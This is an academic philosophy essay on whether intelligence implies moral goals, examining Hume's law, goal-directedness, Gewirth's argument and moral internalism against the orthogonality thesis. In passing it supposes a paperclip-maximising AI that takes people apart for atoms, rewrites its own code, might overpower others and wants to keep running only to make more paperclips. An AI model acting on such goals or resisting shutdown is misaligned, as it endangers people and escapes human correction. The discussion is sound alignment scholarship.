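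In Russell's models, the facts usually leave open which worlds are ideal, and an agent's starting probabilities are the weights it gives to each pairing of facts with ideal worlds. The first agent gives a lot of weight to pairings in which the judges condemn the act and the act is wrong. Hume's law neither requires nor rules out this weighting.

The example is idealised. Harman argues that finite creatures cannot reason with probabilities except in special cases, because the number of combinations grows too fast. Thirty yes-or-no claims already have more than a billion. People who think that moral judgements are really desires may also doubt that such judgements can have probabilities. The experiments in *Moral Bayesianism* tested whether people's degrees of moral judgement obey the rule that the probability of one or the other of two incompatible claims is the sum of their separate probabilities.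 In this respect the moral judgements behaved more like degrees of belief than degrees of desire.

### Versions of Hume's law that go beyond deduction

Some philosophers accept a version of Hume's law that covers every kind of reasonable inference. Väyrynen states it as a premise of the standard argument for ethical intuitionism and assumes for his purposes that it is true. Sturgeon accepts this version of the law, though he rejects intuitionism. Qu finds it in Hume and thinks Hume's remarks on is and ought parallel the argument about induction, but Qu does not defend the view himself. *Metaethics and the Autonomy of Morality* discusses a related thesis, that non-moral claims have no bearing on whether we are justified in accepting a fundamental moral theory.

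This view has some plausibility. If someone tells you that a dog is in pain, so you should stop what you are doing, the reasoning seems fine, probably because you assume that they care about pain and think it bad. Without that assumption, it is hard to see how the fact about the dog supports the conclusion even slightly.

In Bayesian terms, the stronger law would be roughly that a rational agent's starting probabilities should make the most basic oughts, such as "Pain is bad", independent of the facts, so that learning facts never makes those oughts more or less probable. The law would be limited to basic oughts because an agent that already thinks pain is bad can learn that a particular act is bad by learning that it causes pain.

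The rules of probability do not require this independence, so a defender has to argue for it on other grounds. She might say that moral facts have no effects, and that judges would therefore have condemned the same acts whatever the moral truth was. That would give us the second agent in the table. But this is a claim about the nature of moral facts, and philosophers who think that wrongness consists in something like causing needless suffering will reject it. They would expect careful judges to notice suffering and condemn acts that cause it.

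Sinhababu (2022), in *The Reliable Route from Nonmoral Evidence to Moral Conclusions*, argues against the stronger law. He proposes that we identify the psychological processes that produce people's beliefs, measure how often each process produces true ones, and adjust our confidence in moral claims according to the processes behind them. To avoid assuming any moral truths, we can measure a process by its record on non-moral questions or by whether it produces contradictory beliefs. If a process leads half of us to believe that an act is wrong and the other half to believe that it is not, then it is right only half the time on that question, whichever half of us is correct.

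The crucial step is to infer that a way of forming beliefs with a good record on non-moral questions is also reliable on moral ones. Sinhababu defends this step by comparing it to Galileo's use of the telescope. People knew that telescopes worked for distant objects on Earth, and Galileo trusted them about the moons of Jupiter long before anyone could check by going there. In 1676, Ole Rømer used a telescope to observe one of those moons and made the first good estimate of the speed of light. Sinhababu also imagines Ed, who admits that wishful thinking has misled him about sports, investing and love, but still trusts it about a future society reviving his frozen head. Ed should not treat this subject as an exception.

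If Sinhababu is right, the judges' record on other matters could give us a reason to choose numbers like 0.8 and 0.3. But a telescope works for Jupiter's moons because light from them enters it, just as light from a ship does. His opponents doubt that wrongness affects our judgements in any comparable way. The example of Ed is more convincing, and it supports a more modest conclusion, that we should lose confidence in moral beliefs that come from processes we know to be bad.

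Even if the stronger law is true, the belief premise is still false. The standard argument that Väyrynen sets out combines the law with the claims that we have some moral knowledge and that all knowledge by inference ultimately rests on knowledge that does not come from inference. It concludes that we have some moral knowledge without inferring it from anything. Väyrynen thinks that our support for this conclusion should remain conditional for now, because it depends on unsettled questions elsewhere in philosophy. But the argument shows that a person can accept the strongest form of Hume's law and still think that we have ought-beliefs, and even moral knowledge. Nelson likewise notes that someone can accept the gap between facts and oughts and hold that moral knowledge without inference is possible.

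A defender of line 2 could weaken it to a claim about one possible machine. Like the second agent in the table, this machine gives every basic ought a probability that no fact affects, and it never becomes confident of any of them. It obeys the rules of logic and probability, and it could be superb at predicting what people will do, including what they will condemn. Sinhababu would say that it was reasoning badly about morality, but it could still be extremely intelligent in Bostrom's sense. So it seems that a very intelligent machine could learn a great many facts without forming an ought-belief. Hume's law makes this easier to see, because it shows that such a machine is not missing a deduction. But the law gives us no reason to expect that the machines people build will be like this, especially if they learn from text full of ought-sentences.

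## Third check: whether a goal needs a belief about what ought to be

Even if a machine with only facts never formed an ought-belief, the argument would still need the goal premise, that reasoning can give an agent a new final goal only through an ought-belief. The premise sounds right partly because people who explain the argument, such as the AI safety educator Robert Miles, often treat an agent's goals as ought-statements. If goals and ought-statements are different things, an agent might gain a goal without forming any belief about what ought to be.

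### What it takes to have a goal

Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* offers an informal test: an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, we can assume making ice cream is among its goals. Some philosophers treat human desires in much the same way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nora desires tea because she is disposed to get some. On this theory, her pleasant thoughts about tea usually come with the desire but are not part of it. Rival theories give such thoughts and feelings a larger role.

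An agent that maximises expected utility passes the test. Its utility function gives a number to each possible outcome. For each plan, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by the probability of that outcome under that plan and adds up the results. It then carries out the plan with the highest total.

Suppose a planner of this kind runs a workshop for one day, with a utility function that counts paperclips. It has three plans. Using the old machine as it is would make 8,000 paperclips. Repairing it first has a 75% chance of raising the day's output to 12,000 and a 25% chance of leaving time for only 4,000, which gives an expected total of 0.75 × 12,000 + 0.25 × 4,000 = 10,000. The third plan is to close the workshop. The planner also predicts how many hours of rest the staff would get under each plan, but these don't affect its score.

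| Plan | Expected paperclips | Hours of rest for staff |
|---|---|---|
| Run the old machine | 8,000 | 2 |
| Repair it first | 10,000 | 0 |
| Close for the day | 0 | 8 |

To output "Repair it first", the planner had to work out what would happen under each plan, how likely each outcome was, and which of three totals was largest. These are all questions of fact, and the planner answered them without considering whether paperclips are worth making.

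If we change the ranking so that the planner scores plans by hours of rest, it outputs "Close for the day". Its predictions and its information about the workshop stay the same.

Armstrong points out that if we built every AI like this, the orthogonality thesis would be trivially true, because we could substitute any utility function. But many systems, including neural networks and human beings, have no separate utility function to replace. The planner shows that an agent can have a goal without an ought-belief, but not that every intelligent system keeps its goals separate from its knowledge. It also doesn't settle how widely general constructions of agents with arbitrary goals apply.

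The planner does not need a belief that it ought to choose the highest total. Its program outputs the highest total, much as a calculator adds without believing that it ought to add. Storing the sentence "You ought to choose the highest total" in the planner's memory would change nothing unless the program already acted on such sentences. The programmer probably had views about what the planner ought to do, but the planner does not have to share them.

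### Two ways to describe a paperclip-maker

In his page on the orthogonality thesis for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a far more capable paperclip-maker called Clippy and describes it in two ways.

On the simpler description, Clippy reasons with "makes more paperclips than" where we reason with "is better than", so it has something like a rival value system. Yudkowsky thinks this tempts us to repeat the whole debate, this time about justification. If our values are better justified than Clippy's, why can't such an intelligent machine see that? If we answer that Clippy also has its own standard of justification, we can ask the same question about the standards.

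In the description he considers deeper, Clippy consists entirely of factual questions, such as how many paperclips an action would produce. When Clippy takes a person apart for their atoms, it is not disagreeing with anyone about the value of human life, since it never considers the matter. If it rewrites its own code, it chooses the new code by how many paperclips would result. We therefore cannot learn from Clippy's success whether human values are better justified than paperclip-making. Someone can believe in objective moral truth and still think Clippy is possible.

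The planner in the workshop fits the deeper description. The simpler one would fit an agent that used its ordering as we use "better", for example by thinking that other people also ought to make paperclips and blaming them when they did not. That agent would have ought-beliefs. Such agents could exist, but the goal premise is true only if every agent that gains a goal by reasoning is like them.

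### An ought and a report of a goal

By Russell's test, "Paperclips ought to exist" is normative, but "This planner's goal is paperclips" is descriptive. Changing which worlds count as ideal can turn the first sentence from true to false, but the planner still outputs the same plan, so the second sentence stays true. Someone who hates paperclips can agree that they are the planner's goal.

Hume's law therefore does not stop us from inferring an agent's goals from facts about it. Anyone who reads the planner's program can see that it ranks plans by paperclips. Behaviour alone is usually weaker evidence, since a factory that has made paperclips every day for a year may be run for profit and would switch to staples if they sold better. But any conclusion that goes beyond the evidence is uncertain in this way. A machine could also read its own program and learn its goal without forming any view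 about whether that goal is good.

The goal premise is about gaining goals, and a machine could also gain one without an ought-belief. An engineer could design a planner whose predictions and scores depend on the same stored numbers, so that training it to predict better also changes how it scores plans. After training on a lot of text about birds, it might start to rank plans by how many birds would result. By Armstrong's test it would then have a new goal, without ever having concluded that there ought to be more birds.

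A defender could reply that the training changed the goal by a side effect rather than by reasoning. That would save the goal premise, but line 3 of the argument would no longer follow from it, because line 3 is the claim that learning facts never gives a reasoner a new final goal, whether by reasoning or by a side effect.

### Thermostats, chess engines and people

Armstrong's test is easy to pass. A thermostat passes because it brings a room to 20 degrees whether the room starts hot or cold, and a marble passes because it ends up at the bottom of a bowl wherever we let go of it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that we can describe any system with outputs as if it had a goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the description "its goal is to set the temperature to 20 degrees". We need a further principle to decide which descriptions are meaningful,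 and the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed asking how useful the description is.

The marble and the chess engine differ in whether describing them as having a goal is useful. Saying that the marble is trying to reach the bottom adds nothing to what we know from gravity. But someone who knows that the chess engine plays to win can predict, without seeing its code, that it will usually take an undefended queen.

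*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any such measure only shows how well a formal model fits a system. If this is right, "This agent's goal is paperclips" may be more like "This map helps walkers find the station" than "This rock weighs a kilogram". But the sentence about the map is also descriptive, so a report of a goal does not become a claim about what ought to be just because it depends on what helps us predict the system.

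Researchers can still measure something narrower once they have chosen a task. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with what it could have achieved by fully using its capabilities. Random performance scores 0 and full use scores 1. An agent that is bad at measuring blocks will not build the best possible tower, but it can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow. The score separates the agent's pursuit of a goal from its skill, but it would not reveal a final goal that the researchers had not thought of.

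So "goal" does not mean quite the same thing in all three cases. A thermostat reacts to the temperature and predicts nothing. A chess engine predicts and ranks positions, so it plans, but only within chess. A person pursues many goals at once, some of which conflict, and can ask whether a goal is worth having. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades agents by the complexity of their goals, from agents that pursue a single goal fairly directly to agents that break their goals into subgoals. But more subgoals would not by themselves enable a chess engine to ask whether winning matters.

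The orthogonality thesis requires only the kind of goal a planner has, because a very capable machine with that kind of goal could fill the world with paperclips. Some philosophers would say that such a machine lacks something essential to pursuing an end.

### The view that to pursue something is to see it as good

Philosophers call this view the guise of the good. It holds that anyone who acts intentionally sees the action as good in some way. In *The Guise of the Good*, Tenenbaum finds versions of it in Plato, Kant and the twentieth-century philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe.

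Anscombe's version begins with the question "Why?" If a man at a pump says he wants the water to flow a mile further south, we still want to know why. We understand once he adds that children there would otherwise have no clean water. We would be baffled by somebody who spread all his green books on the roof for no particular reason. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across without wanting to hear anything. Quinn thought this disposition could not make sense of what the man does.

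Tenenbaum adds a comparison with belief. To believe that it is raining is to take that to be true, and he suggests that to intend something is likewise to take it to be good. The guise of the good would then give a single account of thought and action, with truth as the standard for belief and goodness as the standard for action.

Critics point to people who do what they think is bad, such as a student who watches a whole season of her favourite series while believing she ought to be studying. Defenders can reply that she sees some good in the series, or that it appears good to her even though she knows better, as a straight stick in water looks bent to people who know it is straight. Velleman, in *The Guise of the Good*, complains that the agent in such theories is "a square" who never does anything intentionally without finding something desirable in it. Kieran Setiya objects that people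 acting intentionally need to know only the reason that explains their action, and they can know this while thinking it a bad reason. Tenenbaum replies that other people can truthfully say I acted for a bad reason, but it is far from clear that I could decide to act for a reason I consider bad.

Setiya's objection seems stronger for machines than for people. The planner has a reason in the explanatory sense, that the repair would lead to more paperclips, and it does not have to decide whether this is a good reason. Versions of the guise of the good differ in how they classify the planner, but its behavior is the same on each. Joseph Raz holds that people act because they believe there is some good in what they do. On his version the planner does not act intentionally, and Tenenbaum notes that a similar view of desires threatens to imply that small children and animals have none. On the version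 Tenenbaum prefers, seeing something as good is part of intending it, not a further belief. The planner might then count as seeing paperclips as good, but it would still have no ought-belief.

Raz's version would support the goal premise, because an agent could not start to pursue something intentionally without believing there was some good in it. But it would also undermine line 2, because every agent with a goal would already have an ought-belief, and so none would have only facts to reason from. Hume's law allows an agent to deduce further oughts from one it already has, and the American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to show that any agent can reach a moral principle this way.

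### Gewirth's argument

Gewirth set out his argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978). Each step is something that an agent must accept from its own point of view. Following the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, we can put the steps like this:

1. I act for a purpose, so I regard my purpose as good.
2. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose, so I must regard them as necessary goods.
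3. So I must have freedom and well-being.
4. So other people should not interfere with my freedom and well-being, which is to say that I have rights to them.
5. I claim these rights simply because I am an agent with purposes, so all agents have them.

"Good" in the first step means only "worth achieving" by the agent's own standards, so a burglar regards his burglary as good. Freedom means controlling one's behaviour by unforced choice, and well-being includes life, health and the other things that successful action requires. In a reply to commentators, Gewirth explains that the rights are at first prudential, because the agent claims them for its own needs, and become moral only at a later step.

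Gewirth argues that any agent contradicts itself unless it accepts that all agents have rights. He does not deduce those rights from the fact that agents need things. His reasoning starts from the agent's own judgement that its purpose is good, so it would not violate Hume's law even if every step were valid.

Many critics attack the step from needing freedom to having a right to it. *Gewirth's Argument* (2021), a Pomona College teaching handout, gives a proof of it by contradiction. If others have no duty to leave my freedom and well-being alone, they may take them away, so it is permissible for me not to have them. But I have already accepted that I must have them.

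In *Williams' False Dilemma*, Beyleveld reports Bernard Williams's answer that an agent need not make any rule about interference. It can regard interference as neither permitted nor forbidden and still want to prevent it. Williams adds that if wanting others not to interfere were enough for a right, I would also have to claim a right to succeed in any particular project I had. He accepts the argument's last step, since if being an agent is enough to give me a right, every other agent has it too.

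Beyleveld, who defends Gewirth, replies that Albert cannot think of himself as the particular agent he is without also thinking of himself as an agent. Albert's reason to defend his freedom rests on what makes him an agent, and Brenda is an agent too. So Beyleveld concludes that each is bound to defend the other's freedom. This does not seem to follow. Every chess player, simply as a player, has a reason to protect her own king but no reason to protect her opponent's. A defender could say that people choose to play chess, whereas Albert is an agent whenever he acts. That would make Albert's reason inescapable, but it would still be a reason to protect only his own freedom.

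Regan (1999), in *Gewirth on Necessary Goods*, argues against the second step using the example of an agent much like a paperclip-maker. Zeke's sole purpose is to glorify the god Baal by performing rituals, so he need not value the freedom to worship Marduk. If Baal cares only that certain bodies make certain movements, Zeke would be content for the high priests to move his body with electrodes in his brain. He need not even value his life, if Baal commands only that he worship while he is alive. Gewirth and Beyleveld think of freedom as a general capacity that serves all purposes. Regan objects that this would make the freedom to paint one's house blue the same as the freedom to paint it orange.

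Some people who heard Regan's paper thought it relied too heavily on fanatics. A machine with a single goal, such as Clippy, is a fanatic in this sense, so Regan's example fits it exactly. If another machine could turn Clippy's parts into more paperclips than Clippy would ever make, Clippy would have no reason to resist. In most situations it would want to keep running and to have many options, since both help it make paperclips. But valuing its own freedom for this purpose does not mean granting rights to anyone else.

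In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2026) wrote Gewirth's argument in the proof-checking program Isabelle, which confirmed that his conclusion follows from their premises. Gewirth supplied the premises that whatever an agent acts for is good for that agent, and that whatever it needs for a good purpose is good for it too. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add others, including the one that introduces the obligation. It is, roughly, that if something is possible, and it is true by definition that it is good for an agent, then it ought to be so. They describe it as the weakest premise they could find for this purpose.

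Gewirth allows "P is good for A" to mean "A is motivated to achieve P". In that sense, making paperclips is good for the planner, but saying so only reports its goal. The added premise would then derive an ought from that report, and nothing in the planner's program commits it to that inference. If "good" means something stronger, the added premise is more plausible, but the planner does not satisfy the first step.

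Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, nevertheless hopes to use Gewirth's argument to protect people from advanced AI. He says that if someone can show that the argument has no errors, it will "trump" the orthogonality thesis for machines able to understand it, whatever their utility functions. He compares it to the theorem that the circle can't be squared with ruler and compass, which holds for every machine, however intelligent it is and whatever its goals.

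A machine would first have to count as an agent of Gewirth's kind. In slides from 2025, Kornai suggests that systems identify themselves as such agents by declaring that they can set their own goals, and that it would not be hard to make language models do this. The planner makes no such declaration. Even for a machine that did, the comparison with geometry is misleading, because squaring the circle is impossible and violating other agents' rights is not. A machine that violated them would at worst contradict itself, and Kornai admits that we see agents living with contradictions all the time.

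## Fourth check: what links a moral belief to motivation

A machine might come to hold ought-beliefs, perhaps by learning from text full of them. Whether it then gains new goals depends on how moral belief connects with motivation. People usually want to do what they believe they ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the example of a woman who thinks she ought to keep a promise, although a stranger needs her help. Ordinarily she will want to keep it. If she decides that the stranger comes first, she will ordinarily want to help the stranger instead. Philosophers disagree about why this happens and whether it has to.

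### Four views of the connection

Here are four views, with the strongest at the top.

- On a view that the philosopher J. L. Mackie found in Plato, grasping a moral truth motivates any mind that grasps it.
- The philosopher Michael Smith holds that anyone who judges an act right has some motivation to do it, or else is irrational.
- Others, such as James Dreier, expect the motivation only in people who are psychologically normal.
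- Externalists, such as David Brink, hold that a moral judgement never guarantees any motivation.

Smith and Dreier both hold qualified forms of internalism. *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* (Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, 2011) describes the form these views share: necessarily, if a person meets condition C and judges that she morally ought to do something, she has at least some motivation to do it. Condition C is rationality for Smith and normality for Dreier.

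Plato's view has no such condition. In the *Republic* he trusts philosopher-kings with unchecked power because their education has acquainted them with the Form of the Good, an eternal standard that exists independently of anyone's mind. On Mackie's reading, knowing the Form is enough to make them pursue it, whatever else they want. Mackie thought objective values would have to work like this and that ordinary moral talk assumes they exist. He believed they don't, so he concluded that such talk is always in error. Most later philosophers think he asked too much of moral facts. For example, a man might see that he ought to visit his uncle but be too depressed to want to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers also seem to agree that moral motivation does not ordinarily override every other kind.

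The AI Alignment Forum page on the orthogonality thesis calls Plato's kind of view "universalist moral internalism" and says it flatly contradicts the thesis. The page lists several ways to resolve the contradiction. Someone could deny that a paperclip-maker is intelligent, even if it builds machinery around a star to collect the star's energy. They could deny that it understands what "right" means, even if it predicts perfectly what people will say is right. Or they could give up the idea that what is right must motivate everybody. The first two save the view by changing how we use "intelligent" and "understand", without changing what the machine does.

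### Smith's view and what became of it

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith argues that to judge an act right is, roughly, to judge that you would want yourself to do it if you were fully rational. Suppose a man believes that he would want to visit his sick aunt if he were thinking clearly, yet he has no wish to visit her. His lack of desire conflicts with his belief. A rational person would resolve the conflict by coming to want to visit her, so moral judgement motivates rational people.

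Smith claims that rational people want to do what they judge best. The neuroscientist and philosopher Adina Roskies suspects that this is less informative than it looks. If being rational just means wanting to do what you judge best, the claim is true by definition. If it means something else, Smith has to say what, and show that people who lack the motivation are also irrational in that sense.

For a machine, the exception for irrational agents matters most. Smith counts an agent as irrational if its desires conflict with its own beliefs about what it would want if it were fully rational. Such an agent may still be excellent at prediction and planning, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence. So a machine could believe that a fully rational version of itself would want to help people, and still plan flawlessly to make paperclips. Smith could fairly criticise the machine, but that would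 not show that it is impossible to build.

Another question is whether the machine's belief would be true. On Smith's account, that depends on whether a fully rational paperclip-maker would want to help people, because there are moral facts only if all fully rational agents would want the same things. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) explains that this had to include every possible being whose desires survive reasoned criticism. If agreement among the people who actually exist were enough, moral facts would depend on what those people happened to want.

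Smith had hoped that careful moral argument would lead ideal reasoners to agree, and he now calls that part of the book a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, modelled on Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each works their moral beliefs into a coherent whole, considers the other's starting points and finds good grounds to reject them. One ends up with utilitarian desires and the other does not. To say which of them started from credible premises, Smith would already have to know what is worth desiring, which the agreement of ideal reasoners was supposed to establish.

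Smith's new argument starts from the proposal that an ideal agent reliably does what it has most reason to do, in its own situation and in any other it might be in. Its success depends on its future self and on other agents, since either could get in its way. Smith argues that ideal agents are therefore more secure if they all want everyone to be able to gain knowledge and satisfy desires, and want not to interfere with anyone. On his view, an agent without these desires is open to criticism.

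A paperclip-maker also benefits when others leave it alone. But this only gives it a reason to want them to behave well, and it might do better by overpowering them. Smith objects that the success of agents strong enough to dominate the rest is fragile, because they might have turned out weaker. Even if he is right, his argument ranks agents from best to worst and doesn't show that the worse ones are impossible. He counts great white sharks as agents, although he thinks they lack the kind of reasons that would make them open to criticism. A paperclip-maker could be far from ideal, like a shark, and still be far better than any of us at getting what it wants.

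### Normal judges and externalists

If moral judgement motivates only psychologically normal people, it is easy to explain why people who are depressed or exhausted can make moral judgements without being motivated by them. But the view implies nothing about most possible machines. Perhaps every normal human being who thinks cruelty wrong feels some reluctance to be cruel, just as every healthy human being who smells rotten meat feels some disgust. We could not infer from the disgust how a chemical sensor reacts to rotten meat, or from the reluctance how a planner with a moral belief ranks its plans.

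Externalists say that a moral judgement needs something else to connect it with motivation. Brink suggests that this connection could still be a deep fact about people. If Hume was right that sympathy runs through human nature, most of us will want to do at least some of what we think morality requires, though someone could lack sympathy and not want to. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir thinks that good people have a desire to be moral, which takes them from judging that they ought to help to wanting to help.

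Smith objects that externalism misdescribes good people. A good person's motivation changes whenever her moral judgement changes, and he thinks externalists can explain this only by giving her a basic desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. She would then want her friends to flourish only because morality required it. Smith thinks good people care about their friends directly, and he calls the other attitude a fetish.

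Copp (1997), in *Belief, reason, and motivation*, replies that a person could be disposed to want directly whatever she comes to believe is right, without a general desire to do right. Svavarsdóttir adds that a wish to help may begin in a desire to be moral and later continue on its own. A woman who first visited a lonely neighbour out of duty may now visit because she likes him. These replies seem sufficient to me. They also describe what an engineer would have to add to a machine with moral beliefs before those beliefs could motivate it, which is either a standing goal of doing what is right or a mechanism that turns each new moral belief into a goal, though an intelligent planner could work well without either.

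### The amoralist

Philosophers usually test these views on the amoralist, a person who judges that an act is wrong but does not care at all. An example would be a man called Carl who cheats pensioners out of their savings. He says that this is wrong, can explain why, and classifies unfamiliar cases of fraud as the rest of us would. He is not depressed or weak-willed, and he feels no reluctance. If Carl is possible and really judges that his frauds are wrong, then moral judgement does not guarantee motivation. If he is also rational and psychologically normal, then it does not guarantee motivation even under Smith's and Dreier's conditions.

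Internalists usually reply that Carl does not really make the judgement. The philosopher R. M. Hare held that people sometimes use moral words "in inverted commas". On this view, Carl means by "wrong" only what other people call wrong. An unrepentant criminal who hopes for a shorter sentence may use the word in the same way when he tells the judge he knows he did wrong. Smith's version is that Carl has never mastered the concept, despite all his correct answers.

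The reply is much less convincing when applied to someone who used to care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who spends twenty years helping the sick and poor because she judges that she ought to. Then she decides she has done enough and loses all motivation to help, though she still thinks she ought to. She is not depressed, and it would be odd to say she has forgotten what "ought" means.

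Some internalists accommodate such cases by requiring less. On what Björklund and colleagues call deferred internalism, a judgement that doesn't motivate still counts as moral if it has the right connection to judgements that do, whether the person's own earlier ones or those of the community. The woman's present judgement then counts as moral because of her twenty years of service, and Carl's might count because he learned the word "wrong" from people who did care.

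People outside philosophy don't seem to share the stricter internalist intuition. When Shaun Nichols asked laypeople about psychopaths, most said that a psychopath can understand moral requirements without being motivated to follow them. Their answers are evidence about how people use words like "understand", so they bear on internalism as an account of our ordinary concept, not on what psychopaths are like.

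Roskies looked for real amoralists among patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. In her account, their moral reasoning and verdicts are normal, but they often fail to act on those verdicts. They also don't show the usual change in the skin's electrical conductance when they see emotionally charged material, which she took as a sign that they lacked motivation. Critics answer that the patients may lack moral beliefs or may have some motivation. Skin conductance is an indirect measure of motivation, so the second answer seems reasonable.

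Imagine a machine in Carl's position. It has read all of moral philosophy and sorts new cases into right and wrong as well as any judge, but it still plans for paperclips. An internalist may insist that it has no moral beliefs. Björklund and colleagues report a relevant comparison from Jon Tresan. Necessarily, every planet orbits a star, but that is because we call something a planet only if it orbits a star. The lump of rock itself could still leave its orbit. Similarly, perhaps we call something a moral belief only if motivation accompanies it. Then the machine's state is not a moral belief, but the machine is still possible and its plans stay the same.

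The internalist's reply also creates a problem for anyone who hopes that intelligence will make machines good. If a state counts as an ought-belief only when it motivates, then showing that intelligent machines will learn to tell right from wrong does not show that they will acquire ought-beliefs. One must also show that they will care about the difference, which is the point in dispute. A machine that classifies acts correctly may lack ought-beliefs in this sense, so we cannot conclude that it cares on the grounds that ought-beliefs always motivate.

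### Belief, desire and the Humean theory

*The Humean Theory of Motivation* (Smith, 1987) gives the best-known modern argument that beliefs never motivate without a desire. The argument rests on the different roles of beliefs and desires.

Suppose Tom believes there is milk in the fridge, and he also wants there to be some. He opens the door and finds none. He should give up the belief, because beliefs are supposed to match the world. He can keep the desire, and may well go to the shop because of it, since desires are supposed to get the world to match them. Philosophers call this a difference in "direction of fit". According to the argument, to be motivated is to have a goal, and to have a goal is to be in a state that persists when the world is not yet as the goal requires, and that disposes you to change the world. Beliefs are not like that, so motivation always needs a desire, together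 with a belief about how to satisfy it.

The workshop planner fits this account well because its predictions function as beliefs and its ranking by paperclips functions as a desire.

Some anti-Humeans suggest that a moral belief both represents how things are and motivates, a combined state that philosophers have called a "besire". Smith thought this incoherent, since one state cannot be disposed both to disappear and to persist when someone discovers that things are otherwise. Margaret Little answers that the state is a belief in one proposition and a desire about another. The belief that racism is wrong, for example, ought to give way if we found good reason to think that racism is not wrong, but as a desire the same state aims at there being less racism. Finding a lot of racism in the world counts against neither the belief nor the desire.

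In his MIT course notes, *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, Holton (2009) makes the same point and concludes that Smith can appeal only to simplicity, because besires explain nothing that a separate belief and desire do not. I think Little and Holton are right that besires are coherent. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply to Smith published the same year as his paper, also denies that his arguments settle the matter.

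But showing that one state can be both a belief and a desire does not show that no agent can have the belief without the desire. Little's example is the virtuous person, whose moral beliefs are part of a fuller understanding of how to live. On this view, anyone who is not moved has failed to understand something. If that is right, the unmoved machine would be missing a piece of understanding, but the orthogonality thesis would be threatened only if no agent could predict and plan superbly without that piece. A defender of the thesis can also allow that some machines would have besires, since one possible machine without them is enough.

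People who appeal to the Humean theory to defend the orthogonality thesis often overestimate how much it supports that thesis. The theory does not explain where desires come from. Smith accepts it and still thinks that rational people come to want what they judge right. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) quotes his remark that Humeans can accept that having certain beliefs and desires together is "rationally required". The conclusion that moral beliefs will not change a machine's goals depends on the stronger claim that beliefs never produce new final desires. People seem to acquire final desires in many ways, so that claim needs its own defence.

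### Lewis's argument about desire and belief in goodness

A more exact proposal is that a rational agent wants something as strongly as it believes the thing would be good, so a 90% belief that a treaty would be good comes with a desire of strength 0.9 for the treaty. If this held for every agent, any change in moral belief would immediately change what the agent wanted. Lewis's *Desire as Belief* (2009, first published in 1988) argues that the proposal conflicts with Bayesian decision theory, the standard mathematical account of how rational agents revise beliefs and value outcomes. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004) explains his original proof and a simpler one from 1996, which the following example uses.

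Let A be "The clinic gets its grant". Suppose an agent gives A and "A is good" a probability of 0.5 each and treats them as independent. There are then four equally likely cases. A friend on the committee truthfully tells the agent only that either the clinic gets its grant or it would be good if it did. This rules out the case where both are false, and the other three now have a probability of 1/3 each.

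| Case | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| A is true, and A is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A is true, but A is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A is false, though A is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A is false, and A is not good | 1/4 | 0 |

The probability that A is good was 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. It is now 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

In decision theory, the value of A is the average value of the cases where A is true, each weighted by its probability given A. A case has value 1 if A is good in it and 0 if not. The two cases where A is true were equally likely before the friend spoke and still are, so the value of A is still 0.5. The agent's belief that A is good has risen to 2/3, so it no longer equals the agent's desire for A, which remains at 0.5.

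Hájek and Pettit report that replacing exact equality with near-equality or proportionality does not help, because the gap can be large in either direction.

Lewis's result does not rule out a machine whose desires depend on its moral beliefs. Suppose we gave the workshop planner a new ranking that scores outcomes by how good they are. It would value A at 0.5 before and after the friend's remark, as decision theory recommends. When it received ordinary evidence that the grant would be good, say from a study of the clinic's patients, its desire for the grant would rise. The planner would then have one standing goal, doing good, along with beliefs about how to achieve it, as a Humean would expect.

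*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* replies that Lewis falsely assumed that learning something can't change the value of A, even when it makes A more likely. The value of A stayed at 0.5 only because of this assumption. In the version of decision theory that Lewis used, the value of a proposition is usually understood as how welcome it would be to learn that it is true, and that depends on how likely you already think it is. If you are almost certain that you will survive the day, hearing that you will is not very exciting. The friend's remark raised the probability of the grant from 1/2 to 2/3, so the news that the clinic had got it would now be less of a surprise.

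The difference can remove the conflict in the example. Suppose the absence of the grant is worth 1 if the grant would not be good and 0 if it would be. After the friend's remark, the three remaining cases are worth 1, 0 and 0, an average of 1/3. News that the clinic got the grant would raise the average to 1/2, a gain of 1/6. If we measure value so that no news counts as 0.5, the value of A is now 0.5 + 1/6 = 2/3, which equals the probability that A is good. The match is partly luck, because if the agent had instead learned that either the clinic does not get the grant or the grant is good, the same arithmetic would give A a value of 5/6, while the probability that A is good would still be 2/3.

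*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* does not defend the original proposal either. Suppose two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard and cannot swim. If you are 95% sure that saving Ann would be good, then under the proposal your desire to save her should have strength 0.95. Saving both seems about twice as desirable, but the proposal can't give that desire a strength of 1.9, because no probability exceeds 1. This happens because the proposal treats goodness as all or nothing.

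*Desire, belief and expectation* (Broome, 1991) had already suggested that a rational person's desires should match expected goodness, which allows for degrees. If saving two people is twice as good as saving one, then an act with a 50% chance of saving two and a 50% chance of saving nobody would be as desirable as saving one for certain. Broome thinks Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept this standard for rational desires. A paperclip-maker that failed to meet it could still count and plan just as well.

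### When moral knowledge would threaten the orthogonality thesis

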